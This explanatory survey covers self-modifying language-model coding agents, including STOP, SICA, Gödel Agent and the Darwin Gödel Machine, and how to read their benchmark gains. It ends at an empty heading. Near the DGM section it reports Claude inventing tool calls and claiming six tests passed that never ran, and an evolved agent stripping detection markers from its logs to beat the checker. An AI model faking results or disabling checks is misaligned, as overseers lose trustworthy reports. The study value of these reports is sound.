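# Self-modifying language-model agents: how far they improve and why the gains level off

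## What a self-modifying agent is and how its progress is measured

A self-modifying agent is a computer program, built around a large language model, that rewrites parts of its own code and keeps the rewrites that seem to help. The best-known examples are coding agents, which take a description of a software problem, look through the relevant files, change them and run tests. Because a coding agent is itself software, its developers can also have it work on its own source files. If each version is a slightly better programmer than the one before, it may also be slightly better at writing the next version. The gains could then compound, or they could shrink with each round and eventually stop. Telling these outcomes apart takes some care, because the usual way of charting a run can show a rise even when the agent hasn't improved.

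### The model and the scaffold

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as part of an agent only once it is in a loop with tools and memory. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is everything in that loop apart from the model: the standing instructions, tools, stored notes, and control logic that determines what happens next and when to stop.

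A scaffold can be very small. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Terminus 2, which gives the model a single tool, a terminal session. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the current contents of the terminal, and the model replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, some commands and a note on whether the task is complete. The scaffold types the commands into the terminal, and the cycle repeats. Larger scaffolds add features such as code search, summaries of long outputs, or a second call to the model to review the first one's work.

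The choice of scaffold matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the share of real software problems GPT-4 solved in one set ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. People designed both scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent could have made the same improvement by itself. The gap may also be narrowing. Pi and colleagues expect complex scaffolding to help less as models improve, though they offer this as a reason for working on models and did not measure it.

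*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent at round *t* as Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ). S is the agent's memory, skills, tools and context, H is its control flow, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. S and H together make up the scaffold. With a frozen model, θ stays the same in every round, so any real improvement has to come from changes to S or H.

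Researchers freeze the model mainly because training one is expensive, whereas a scaffold is a folder of text files that a program can copy, change, run and restore within minutes. Python can express any computation, so the programming language doesn't limit what the scaffold can become. But the frozen model still reads the problem, picks the commands and writes the patch, and in most of these systems a frozen model also edits the scaffold.

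### One round of the loop

A search program outside the agent begins each round by choosing a parent, the agent to edit. The simplest rule is to choose the best-scoring agent so far, called the incumbent. Other systems choose from an archive of earlier agents, including weaker ones.

Suppose the parent can change a file only by rewriting the whole file. The editor, which may be the parent or a separate agent, reads the logs of tasks that the parent failed. It finds that the parent dropped a function while copying out a long file, and proposes a tool that replaces only a given range of lines. To make the child, the editor copies the parent, adds the tool to the scaffold's code, and adds a sentence to the instructions telling the model that the tool exists. This example is invented, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists better editing tools among the changes its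 system made to itself.

The search then runs a check that takes little compute to confirm that the child runs at all. Zhang and colleagues also require that the child can still edit a codebase, because otherwise it could not produce children of its own. A child that passes then attempts the selection tasks, whose scores decide which agents survive. Zhou and colleagues write the next agent, Aₜ₊₁, as the candidate if the search accepts it and as the current agent, Aₜ, if it does not. If the search has an archive, it can keep a child for later editing without making it the agent people use.

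Scoring takes the most compute because every selection task is a full working session with many calls to the model, so researchers limit how many tasks they run. Zhang and colleagues give each new child ten tasks and run more only on children that look strong. This is sensible, but scores based on few tasks are rough, and the search is guided by them.

### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

Papers use "self-modifying" for quite different things. In the most modest sense, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. This improves only that answer. Chen and colleagues point out that the revision is lost when the episode ends, while changes to a scaffold accumulate. They also cite an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without an outside signal, such as a test result, that shows where it went wrong.

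Another kind of system uses an editor that never changes to improve a separate agent's scaffold. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a method from 2024 and 2025, a fixed "meta agent" writes a series of task-solving agents and uses each one's score when writing the next.

In recursive self-improvement, the improved agent becomes the next editor. This should help if, as Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume, an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks is also better at editing itself, since editing a scaffold is a coding task. The assumption is plausible but needs its own test, because a tool that helps an agent find a bug in a web framework may be of little use in deciding what is wrong with a scaffold. Zhou and colleagues note that solving tasks and revising one's own code expose different failures. A fixed editor could also produce a rising score, and Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026)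 hold in another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

### From proof to testing

The idea is much older than language models. The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue, but it leaves the size of the steps open. For example, if the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, improvement continues forever but the total never exceeds 20 points.

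Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, later gave self-improvement a mathematical form. The machine that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes starts with a problem-solving program and a proof searcher, and it may rewrite both. It holds axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its utility, which is typically the reward it can expect between now and the end of its life:

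u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher works through pairs of possible rewrites and proofs. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that switching to the new code now yields higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes continuing the search, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite. From this, Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources, so the machine cannot get stuck with a change that looks good now but blocks a better one later.

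Schmidhuber's machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take more time or memory than it has. For a language-model agent, that would rule out practically every improvement. For example, whether a new tool for running tests helps depends on how the model's training makes it respond to the tool, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that response. Zhang and colleagues observe that a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

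Later systems therefore try the change and look at the score. This makes the loop practical but gives up both parts of Schmidhuber's guarantee. A good score on a sample of tasks only estimates the child's ability, and a search that follows scores can get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes the agent worse even though larger changes could lead to a much better design. Zhang and colleagues keep an archive to help avoid getting stuck this way.

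### The benchmarks

Researchers often measure progress on three sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the issue trackers of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else. The coding tool aider's Polyglot benchmark (2024) has 225 programming exercises in six languages, chosen from 697 because at most three of seven leading models could solve each one. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each task runs in its own isolated environment, and a test script checks the result.

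Scores are usually pass@1, the share of tasks the agent solves in a single attempt. The public Polyglot ranking uses pass@2, which allows a second attempt after the agent sees the test results. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1 on the same exercises, so their figures can't be compared directly with the public ranking.

A benchmark's size also limits how finely it can measure. Each task counts for 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench. Pi and colleagues report 27.4 ± 2.4 on Terminal-Bench for one of their models and 23.9 ± 2.8 for a much larger competitor, and those ranges overlap.

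### How to read a best-so-far curve

Most papers on self-modifying agents plot the score of the incumbent, the best-scoring agent so far, against the number of rounds. If s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are the scores of the agents in the order the run produced them, the curve shows max(s₀, …, sₙ), so it can never fall. A run that produced one lucky child and then fifty bad ones would appear as a step followed by a level line.

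Chance alone can make an agent's measured scores rise quickly and then plateau. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, a 2026 paper, divides Terminal-Bench into 36 development tasks and 53 held-out tasks, and its starting agent solves 21 of the 36, or 58%. If the agent had an independent 58% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.58 × 0.42 / 36), or about 8 points. If an editor then produced children exactly as good as the parent, the best of ten should score about 13 points above the true rate, and the best of eighty about 20. A chart of the best score would show a gain of 13 points in ten rounds and 7 more in the next seventy, even though the agent's ability had not changed. This calculation overstates the effect, because an agent solves some real tasks every time and others never, so its scores vary less. An easy check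 is to run the best-scoring child again, preferably on held-out tasks, and see how much of the gain remains.

A curve can also flatten because the benchmark has no room left for higher scores. Aider replaced its earlier test of 133 exercises when the leading model had solved 112 of them and each new record came from solving one or two more. Progress on SWE-bench Verified also slowed, with top scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, often tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so an agent that solved everything else would score around 84%. Models can exceed that limit if they remember the answers from training,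 and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce fixes or problem details for some tasks.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than a year later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Top scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Agents that score 80% must therefore be passing some of the broken tasks. Some tasks are broken because their tests are so loose that incomplete fixes pass.

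If the winner's score holds up on a second run and solvable tasks remain, two explanations are left. The search may be stuck, either because the editor keeps offering variations on one idea or because any one edit to the incumbent lowers the score. Or there may be a true ceiling, where the remaining tasks need something that the frozen model cannot do in any scaffold. One curve is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, but several runs with different starting agents and search rules can help. If one run climbs past the level where the others stopped, that level was not a ceiling. If they all stop at about the same level, a ceiling becomes more likely, though an untried search might still get further.

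### What a run has to show

Zhou and colleagues ask for held-out tasks, equal budgets and a comparison with an agent that received no updates. Wu and colleagues add that the agent should keep its old abilities and that its way of producing updates should itself get better. Put together with the problems above, this gives a list of questions for any run that claims sustained improvement:

- Does the final agent beat the starting agent on held-out tasks, with enough repeated runs to rule out luck?
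- Would the starting agent have done as well on the same budget, simply by making more attempts at each task?
- Do the edits repair the failures that prompted them more often than they repair the parent's other failures? If not, the editor's diagnosis is adding little, and selection among more or less random changes is doing the work.
- Which tasks could the parent solve that the child cannot?
- Does the improved agent write better edits than the original agent when both start from the same parent?
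- Do the later rounds still add anything, and does that hold in more than one run? A large jump in the first few rounds followed by nothing is an improvement, but nobody should call it sustained.

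## Early runs that improve one program at a time: STOP and SICA

The first language-model systems of this kind, built between 2023 and 2025, worked on one program at a time. Each round produced one new program, and the next round started either from that program or from the best one so far. STOP and SICA, the best documented of these systems, both report that the model's ideas for improvement became narrower as a run went on.

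### STOP: an improver that rewrites itself

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, starts from something much simpler than a coding agent. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, begin with a short Python program called an improver, which tries to make other programs better. An improver I takes a utility function u that scores any solution, a current solution s, and a language model L. It returns a new solution:

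s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) much higher than u(s)

The seed improver, I₀, prompts the model with the current solution and a description of the utility function to get a batch of candidate improvements, then scores them and returns the best. The main experiments used a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

To judge an improver, Zelikman and colleagues run it on a set D of tasks, each consisting of a utility function and a starting solution, and take the average:

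û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

They call this the meta-utility. In plain words, it is the average score of the programs that come out when the improver has worked on them. Since the improver is itself a program, and û gives it a score, it can also work on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the first round, I₀ receives its own source code as the solution to improve and û as the score to raise. It puts the code and a description of û into its usual prompt, and GPT-4 writes several new improvers. STOP scores each one by running it on every task in D, where the improver calls GPT-4 again to generate better solutions. I₀ then returns the new improver with the highest average score, which becomes I₁. In the second round, I₁ rewrites itself using whatever search method GPT-4 gave it in the first. Each round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

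The prompt for a rewrite describes û as an average over tasks but omits the tasks, which makes it harder for GPT-4 to write an improver that suits only those tasks. STOP has no outer rule that restores the old improver when the new one is worse, so its curve can fall, unlike a curve of the best score so far.

### Results with GPT-4 and with weaker models

The main task was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some of the ten positions in a string of bits, and the string's label depends on whether those positions hold an odd number of ones. A program gets 100 labelled strings, a few of them mislabelled, and has to label 20 new ones. Guessing scores 50%. There are only 1,024 possible rules, so a program that tried them all should score close to 100%.

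Zelikman and colleagues used five instances of this task for selection and 50 new ones for testing. Averaged over five runs with GPT-4, the test score started at about 61% with the seed improver and rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, though they warn that a single run may not improve in every round. They also tested a simple hand-written improver, which keeps asking for better versions of its best result until its budget runs out. It scored 64.2%, so a gain of two or three points over the seed would not have been impressive.

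With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Mixtral, the same loop lowered average performance. GPT-3.5 started higher than GPT-4, at 65%, but only 12% of its 25 runs gained at least 3%. It often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. For example, some of its improvers made random replacements in a program's text, which did little damage to a short parity solver but more to the improver's longer code. When most proposals were harmful, the loop could select an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Such an improver returns itself when applied to its own code, so nothing changes from then on.

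GPT-4 started lower mainly because it wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. The model with the higher starting score was worse at improving its scaffold. This is only one task, but it is a reason to doubt that a benchmark score measures an agent's ability to improve itself.

The loop also depends on a sound utility function. In an early version of the parity task, a program could return its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code then reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues had to repair the scoring code because a search guided by scores would keep such a program.

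### Transfer to new tasks

After four rounds on the parity task, Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers on five other tasks without changing it further.

| New task | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| String grid distance, a competition puzzle | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment: placing facilities at locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT: making a logical formula true | 21.2% | 75.1% |
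| Max-cut: splitting a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver did better on all five tasks, and on 3-SAT by a wide margin. This is good evidence that it had not just memorised the parity task. But it is only one improver, chosen because it did well, and its code suggests that some of its advantage may come from making more attempts. The seed requests one batch of candidates, while this improver requests three, at different temperatures (the setting that controls how varied the model's output is). The code also recalculates the temperatures from the scores, but this doesn't affect the sampling, because Python continues to loop over the original list. Selecting improvers by score would not remove these lines, since they have no effect on the result.

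The STOP paper also contains a mathematical guarantee about transfer, though a weak one. With n independently drawn tasks, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average of every improver up to l characters long lies within ε of its true average over tasks of that kind, where

ε = √[(l × ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n]

and |Σ| is the number of different characters available. For improvers of up to 2,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 and δ = 5%, getting ε down to 10 points would take more than 900,000 tasks. STOP used five copies of one task, so the table above says far more about transfer than the theorem does.

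### Later edits became smaller

GPT-4 proposed many search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few solutions and tries to improve each of them. Others included simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on, and genetic algorithms, which mutate and combine solutions. Many of the genetic algorithms changed random characters in the code, which was hopeless, but some sensibly had the language model write the mutations.

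Zelikman and colleagues noticed that the proposals became less creative and the changes smaller over the rounds, even though the prompt always asked for a novel and non-trivial idea. Later edits usually kept the central method and added to it, for instance by storing scores to avoid computing them twice. One likely reason is that the seed is only a few lines long, so almost any textbook search method is a large change to it, but once a method works, replacing it is riskier than adding to it.

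The STOP paper also gives a counterexample. In one run, the first edit made the temperature depend on the number of remaining calls, and the second made the search stop early when it was no longer finding improvements. GPT-4 didn't add the main idea, switching at random between cautious sampling and more adventurous sampling at a high temperature, until the seventh step. The eighth step added a counter to check which worked better. Stopping this run after four rounds, as in the transfer test, would have missed the main idea.

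These remarks about how inventive the edits were come from reading the code. They don't show how much each edit raised the score, since a dull edit can help more than a clever one. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on machine-learning research problems, tracks scores over repeated revisions. GPT-4o and Claude improved gradually, other models levelled off after a few revisions, and the code kept growing without a matching gain in performance. Those agents revised a solution rather than their own scaffold, so the parallel is loose.

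### SICA: a coding agent that edits its own code

SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, is much closer than STOP to the agents that programmers use. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) ran it mostly on the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used OpenAI's o3-mini for a sub-agent that handled hard reasoning. The starting agent could open and overwrite files, run shell commands and delegate work to sub-agents. A separate model call, the "overseer", checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or off task.

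Each round of SICA begins with a test of the newest agent on a set of benchmarks. The best agent so far then looks through the stored results of all earlier agents, including the problems on which they did best and worst, chooses one improvement and writes it into the codebase to produce the next agent. In a typical round, one sub-agent studied the records and suggested a feature, a second wrote and tested it, and a third checked it independently.

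The incumbent is the agent with the highest utility, which combines its score with its cost and running time on each problem:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

SICA stops an agent after 300 seconds and halves its utility for that problem. Raising the score by 10 points adds as much utility as saving $2 or 60 seconds per problem. An agent that gave up immediately at no cost would get 0.5, about the same as one that solved the problem but spent $10 and nearly five minutes on it. The formula therefore strongly rewards making the agent fast and cheap as well as capable.

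### The run, round by round

Robeyns and colleagues tested their agent on 50 random problems from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style programming questions from LiveCodeBench, and two benchmarks of their own. One tests file editing, and the other tests whether the agent can find where a codebase defines a given symbol, such as a function name. The 15-round run cost about $7,000. The table gives the edit listed for each round and three of the four scores, in per cent.

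| Round | Edit | SWE-bench subset | Finding symbols | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 17 | 35 | 65 |
| 1 | Tool that chooses how to edit a file | 14 | 32 | 62 |
| 2 | Quicker tool for overwriting files | 17 | 31 | 58 |
| 3 | Edits that specify only the changed lines | 22 | 33 | 64 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the edit checker | 38 | 31 | 54 |
| 5 | Summaries of relevant code | 30 | 31 | 59 |
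| 6 | Clean-up of inputs to the editing tool | 37 | 31 | 64 |
| 7 | Tracking of file states to verify edits | 33 | 35 | 58 |
| 8 | Shorter reports of each edit | 27 | 33 | 64 |
| 9 | Symbol finder that parses the code | 47 | 40 | 61 |
| 10 | Special route for file-editing tasks | 46 | 41 | 66 |
| 11 | Size threshold for large files | 44 | 43 | 70 |
| 12 | Symbol finder that also uses text search | 44 | 38 | 64 |
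| 13 | Edit reports trimmed according to context | 27 | 40 | 61 |
| 14 | Faster parsing in the symbol finder | 53 | 34 | 67 |
| 15 | None listed | 51 | 40 | 71 |

The rise from 17% to 53% on the 50 SWE-bench problems is too large to be luck. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, so the 36-point rise is about four times the standard deviation of the difference.

The individual jumps are harder to explain. The score rose by 16 points in round 4, but the listed edit only simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain, which seems unlikely to have helped the agent fix eight more bugs. The new editing tools from the previous rounds may have started to help, or the agent may have been lucky. The 20-point jump in round 9 is more likely to reflect a real improvement. The agent had just gained a tool that finds definitions by parsing the code, its score for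 finding symbols rose too, and its SWE-bench score stayed between 44% and 47% for the next three rounds.

After that, there is little sign of further progress. The average SWE-bench score was about 18% in rounds 0 to 3, 33% in rounds 4 to 8, and 45% in rounds 9 to 15. These groupings were chosen after seeing the results, so they are rough. Within the last group, the scores vary about as much as expected by chance, apart from the collapse in round 13. A best-so-far curve would still show a new record in round 14, but that record is the highest of 16 scores on the tasks used for selection, and the agent would probably have scored lower on new problems.

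Scores on the other benchmarks changed less. LiveCodeBench rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance, and file editing rose from 82% to 91%. The average across all four benchmarks, weighted equally, rose from 50% to 63%.

### A low starting point

SICA's starting score was very low for its model. Anthropic reported 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a simple prompt and two tools, a shell and a file editor. Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper reports 53.0% for OpenHands, a human-built scaffold running the same model. These figures cover all 500 problems, and SICA worked under a tight time limit, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that most of SICA's 36-point gain only brought it up to what a competent programmer would have built at the start.

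Robeyns and colleagues largely agree. They say the five-minute limit probably lowered the early scores and that much of the initial gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. This is a real improvement in the agent, but it is a one-off because once editing is quick enough to finish in time, more speed does little for the score.

Newer models have made the absolute numbers obsolete. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, lists a score of 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next model in the series, with a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 reaches 82.6% with the same scaffold.

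### Tasks on which the model was already strong

In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The editor added a geometry specialist, a tool for symbolic algebra and several ways of checking an answer, but the scores hardly improved. The logs show that the main agent often just passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent, so most of the scaffold did not contribute to the answer. Robeyns and colleagues also suspect that crude instructions on how to reason disrupted a model already trained to reason.

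SICA's search apparently missed some of the gain available from its frozen models, so its results don't show that it had reached their limit. The starting agent averaged 76% on AIME and GPQA. On its own, o3-mini set to high reasoning effort scores 87% and 79%, an average of 83%, which leaves little for a scaffold to add. But an agent that only passed each question to o3-mini at that setting and returned the answer might have beaten the starting agent by 7 points.

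### Few new ideas and a strong pull from early ones

Robeyns and colleagues say that one of their main difficulties was getting the agent to propose changes that were new, interesting and feasible all at once. Each bad idea took up a long editing session and then a full run of the benchmarks. Runs were also path dependent, meaning that their outcomes depended on early choices. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, it tended to keep proposing variations on it.

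The list of edits fits this account. Ten of the 14 concern file editing, and the other four concern finding or summarising code. None changes how the agent diagnoses a bug or decides whether its fix is right, although both matter a great deal on SWE-bench.

The benchmarks and the utility function could also explain this. Two of the four benchmarks specifically tested file editing and finding symbols, and half of the utility rewarded low cost and speed. An editor that used its results to try to raise its utility would have worked on these things even if it had plenty of other ideas. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the run with different benchmarks, or with the same benchmarks and a different first edit.

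### How much one lineage can show

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent rewrite its code in memory while it runs, including the code that decides on the rewrites. Its tasks were cheap enough to allow a hundred runs, which give some idea of how much the results of such runs vary. On a set of multilingual mathematics problems, with GPT-3.5 answering the questions, the agent reached 64.2%, against 28.0% for the step-by-step prompting from which it started. A version without restrictions reached 90.6%, but mainly because the agent began to call stronger models such as GPT-4o, so that figure is weak evidence of what a scaffold can do for a frozen model.

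The score dropped temporarily in 92 of the 100 runs, and 14 runs ended below their starting score. Four runs stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed to keep improving itself. If 14% of STOP's runs also ended below their starting score, a set of five runs would include no such failure almost half the time. Five good runs therefore don't show that a method is reliable, and SICA's main result comes from a single run.

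Yin and colleagues also varied the starting program on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Strong starting programs improved slightly and soon levelled off. Weak ones gained more but never overtook Tree of Thought, an existing method that has the model explore several lines of reasoning. As with SICA, the size of the gain depended heavily on how weak the starting program was.

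In one run, after six failed attempts to improve its prompts, the agent stopped using GPT-3.5 to solve the puzzles and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved all of them. The earlier plateau was a limit only of scaffolds that relied on the model to do the arithmetic, but anyone who had stopped the run after the sixth attempt might have mistaken it for the limit of GPT-3.5 itself.

A single successful lineage is enough to prove that an agent can improve its scaffold, and readers can inspect every change in its log. But one lineage is not enough to estimate the typical gain or explain why the run levelled off. Neither the STOP nor the SICA experiment included a matching run with a fixed editor, so we can't tell whether the improved programs were better editors.

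One remedy for path dependence is to keep an archive of agents and edit weaker ones as well as the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this and reached a final SWE-bench score of 50.0%, compared with 39.7% for a greedy version of it, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys these systems.

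## Runs that keep an archive of past agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses tests in place of the proofs in Schmidhuber's machine. It also replaces the single lineage of STOP and SICA with a growing family tree in which any working agent can become a parent again. Two later systems build on DGM. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) changes how the search picks parents, and the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) changes the information the editor receives before making an edit.

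### One round of DGM

DGM's starting agent is deliberately simple. It has one tool that runs shell commands and another that views or overwrites whole files, and the frozen model decides when to use them. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues ran it with the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model SICA mostly used. On Polyglot, Claude edited the agent's code and o3-mini solved the exercises.

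Each round begins with the choice of a parent. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and the search draws parents at random in proportion to their weights. The weight rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%, and falls as the agent has more children. For example, an agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

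OpenAI's o1 model then diagnoses why the parent failed one task. It reads the parent's code, the log of the task, the patch the parent produced, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and write it up as a GitHub-style issue report. The parent handles this report like any other programming task, working on a copy of its own code.

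The child takes its tests in stages, starting with ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200. Polyglot has no 200-task stage. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score.

The 200 SWE-bench tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and about three quarters of them come from the web framework Django. DGM's scores therefore don't transfer directly to the full benchmark.

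### The 80-round runs

Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its best SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, a human-built scaffold, scores 51.0% on DGM's 200 tasks with the same model. Like SICA, DGM started far below existing human-built agents and ended close to them.

On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested both agents on all 225 exercises, where the starting agent scored 14.2% and the winner 30.7%. The winner's score fell by about 7 points, as expected when a search picks the highest of many rough scores, while the starting agent's barely changed. The full set includes the 50 selection tasks. If the winner again solved 19 of those, it solved 50 of the other 175, or about 29%. That is twice the starting agent's rate, so the improvement is real, but it is closer to 14 points than to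 the 24 measured on the selection tasks.

In the SWE-bench run, two agents in the winning agent's lineage, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. The run therefore still produced record scores in its last 24 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have continued to improve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes the two dips in score as detours that a greedy search would not have taken. That may be right, but chance alone moves a score on 60 tasks by about 6 points, so a dip could also be an unlucky result for a good agent. An archive helps in both cases, because one low score doesn't end a lineage.

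### The six edits behind the best agent

Only six edits separate the starting agent from the SWE-bench winner:

1. Try again, up to three times in all, if the patch is empty or changes only test files.
2. View a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. Replace a given piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.
4. Summarise the conversation when it becomes too long for the model.
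5. Produce up to three candidate patches, run the project's existing tests on each, and keep the best.
6. Show each new attempt the earlier patches and their test results.

A large part of the family tree descends from the agent that introduced the text-replacement tool, which makes a replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file and otherwise returns an error. Another agent in the archive addressed the same problem with a more complex tool that edits by line or by token. Zhang and colleagues point out that two versions of the same idea can perform very differently, so it helps if the search can try several.

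The last two edits give the agent several attempts at each task, so the winning agent uses more computation per task than the starting agent. Some of the gain may come from test-time scaling, which people could have added to the starting agent without any search. The starting code also contained more than its two tools. The unchanged lines of the first patch already import a function called "score_tie_breaker", which DGM's fifth edit uses to choose between patches, so people had apparently written that function in advance.

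The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost around $350, so these tests alone would come to about $14,000 for the 41 of 80 children (51.3%) that could still edit code. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost around $5.

### Parts of the loop that the agent could not edit

DGM's agents could rewrite their own prompts, tools and control flow. They could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the tests, or the o1 diagnosis and its prompt. The fixed diagnosis matters for any claim about recursion, because o1 selects what to improve and a better agent can only become better at carrying out the improvement. The diagnosis prompt also includes human advice, for example that tools should work on any code repository and that the agent should avoid endless loops.

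Zhang and colleagues used o1 to diagnose the agents because it reasoned better than the other models they had, but they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself. They kept the search procedure fixed to save computation. A later system, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for generating improvements editable.

Since o1 could read the hidden tests, it could in principle have passed answers into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

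Zhang and colleagues did find a clear case of cheating in a side experiment. When its context grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. They ran DGM for 150 rounds to fix this, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, with a maximum score of 2. Their scaffold put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the scoring code counted it as a fake call.

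One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting claimed tool results when no tool had run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits, one of which removed the markers from the log. With no markers for the model to copy, the scoring code detected no fakes, but the model still invented tool calls. Zhang and colleagues had told the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the scoring code from it. This kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide the code.

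### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two winning scaffolds in settings where the search had not run. The scores are in per cent.

| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
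| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The scaffold that DGM evolved on SWE-bench scores 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the 30.7% scored by the scaffold it evolved on Polyglot itself. General improvements, such as better editing tools, must therefore have been enough to produce most of the Polyglot run's gain.

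The other scaffold does much worse. It gains nine tasks out of 200 on SWE-bench, which could easily be chance, and three exercises out of 225 with each of the two Claude models. These gains hardly support a claim of generality, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence for it too. Perhaps this scaffold mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raises its Polyglot score by 18 points, which is slightly more than the gain from 80 rounds of self-modification.

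### HGM: judging an agent by its descendants

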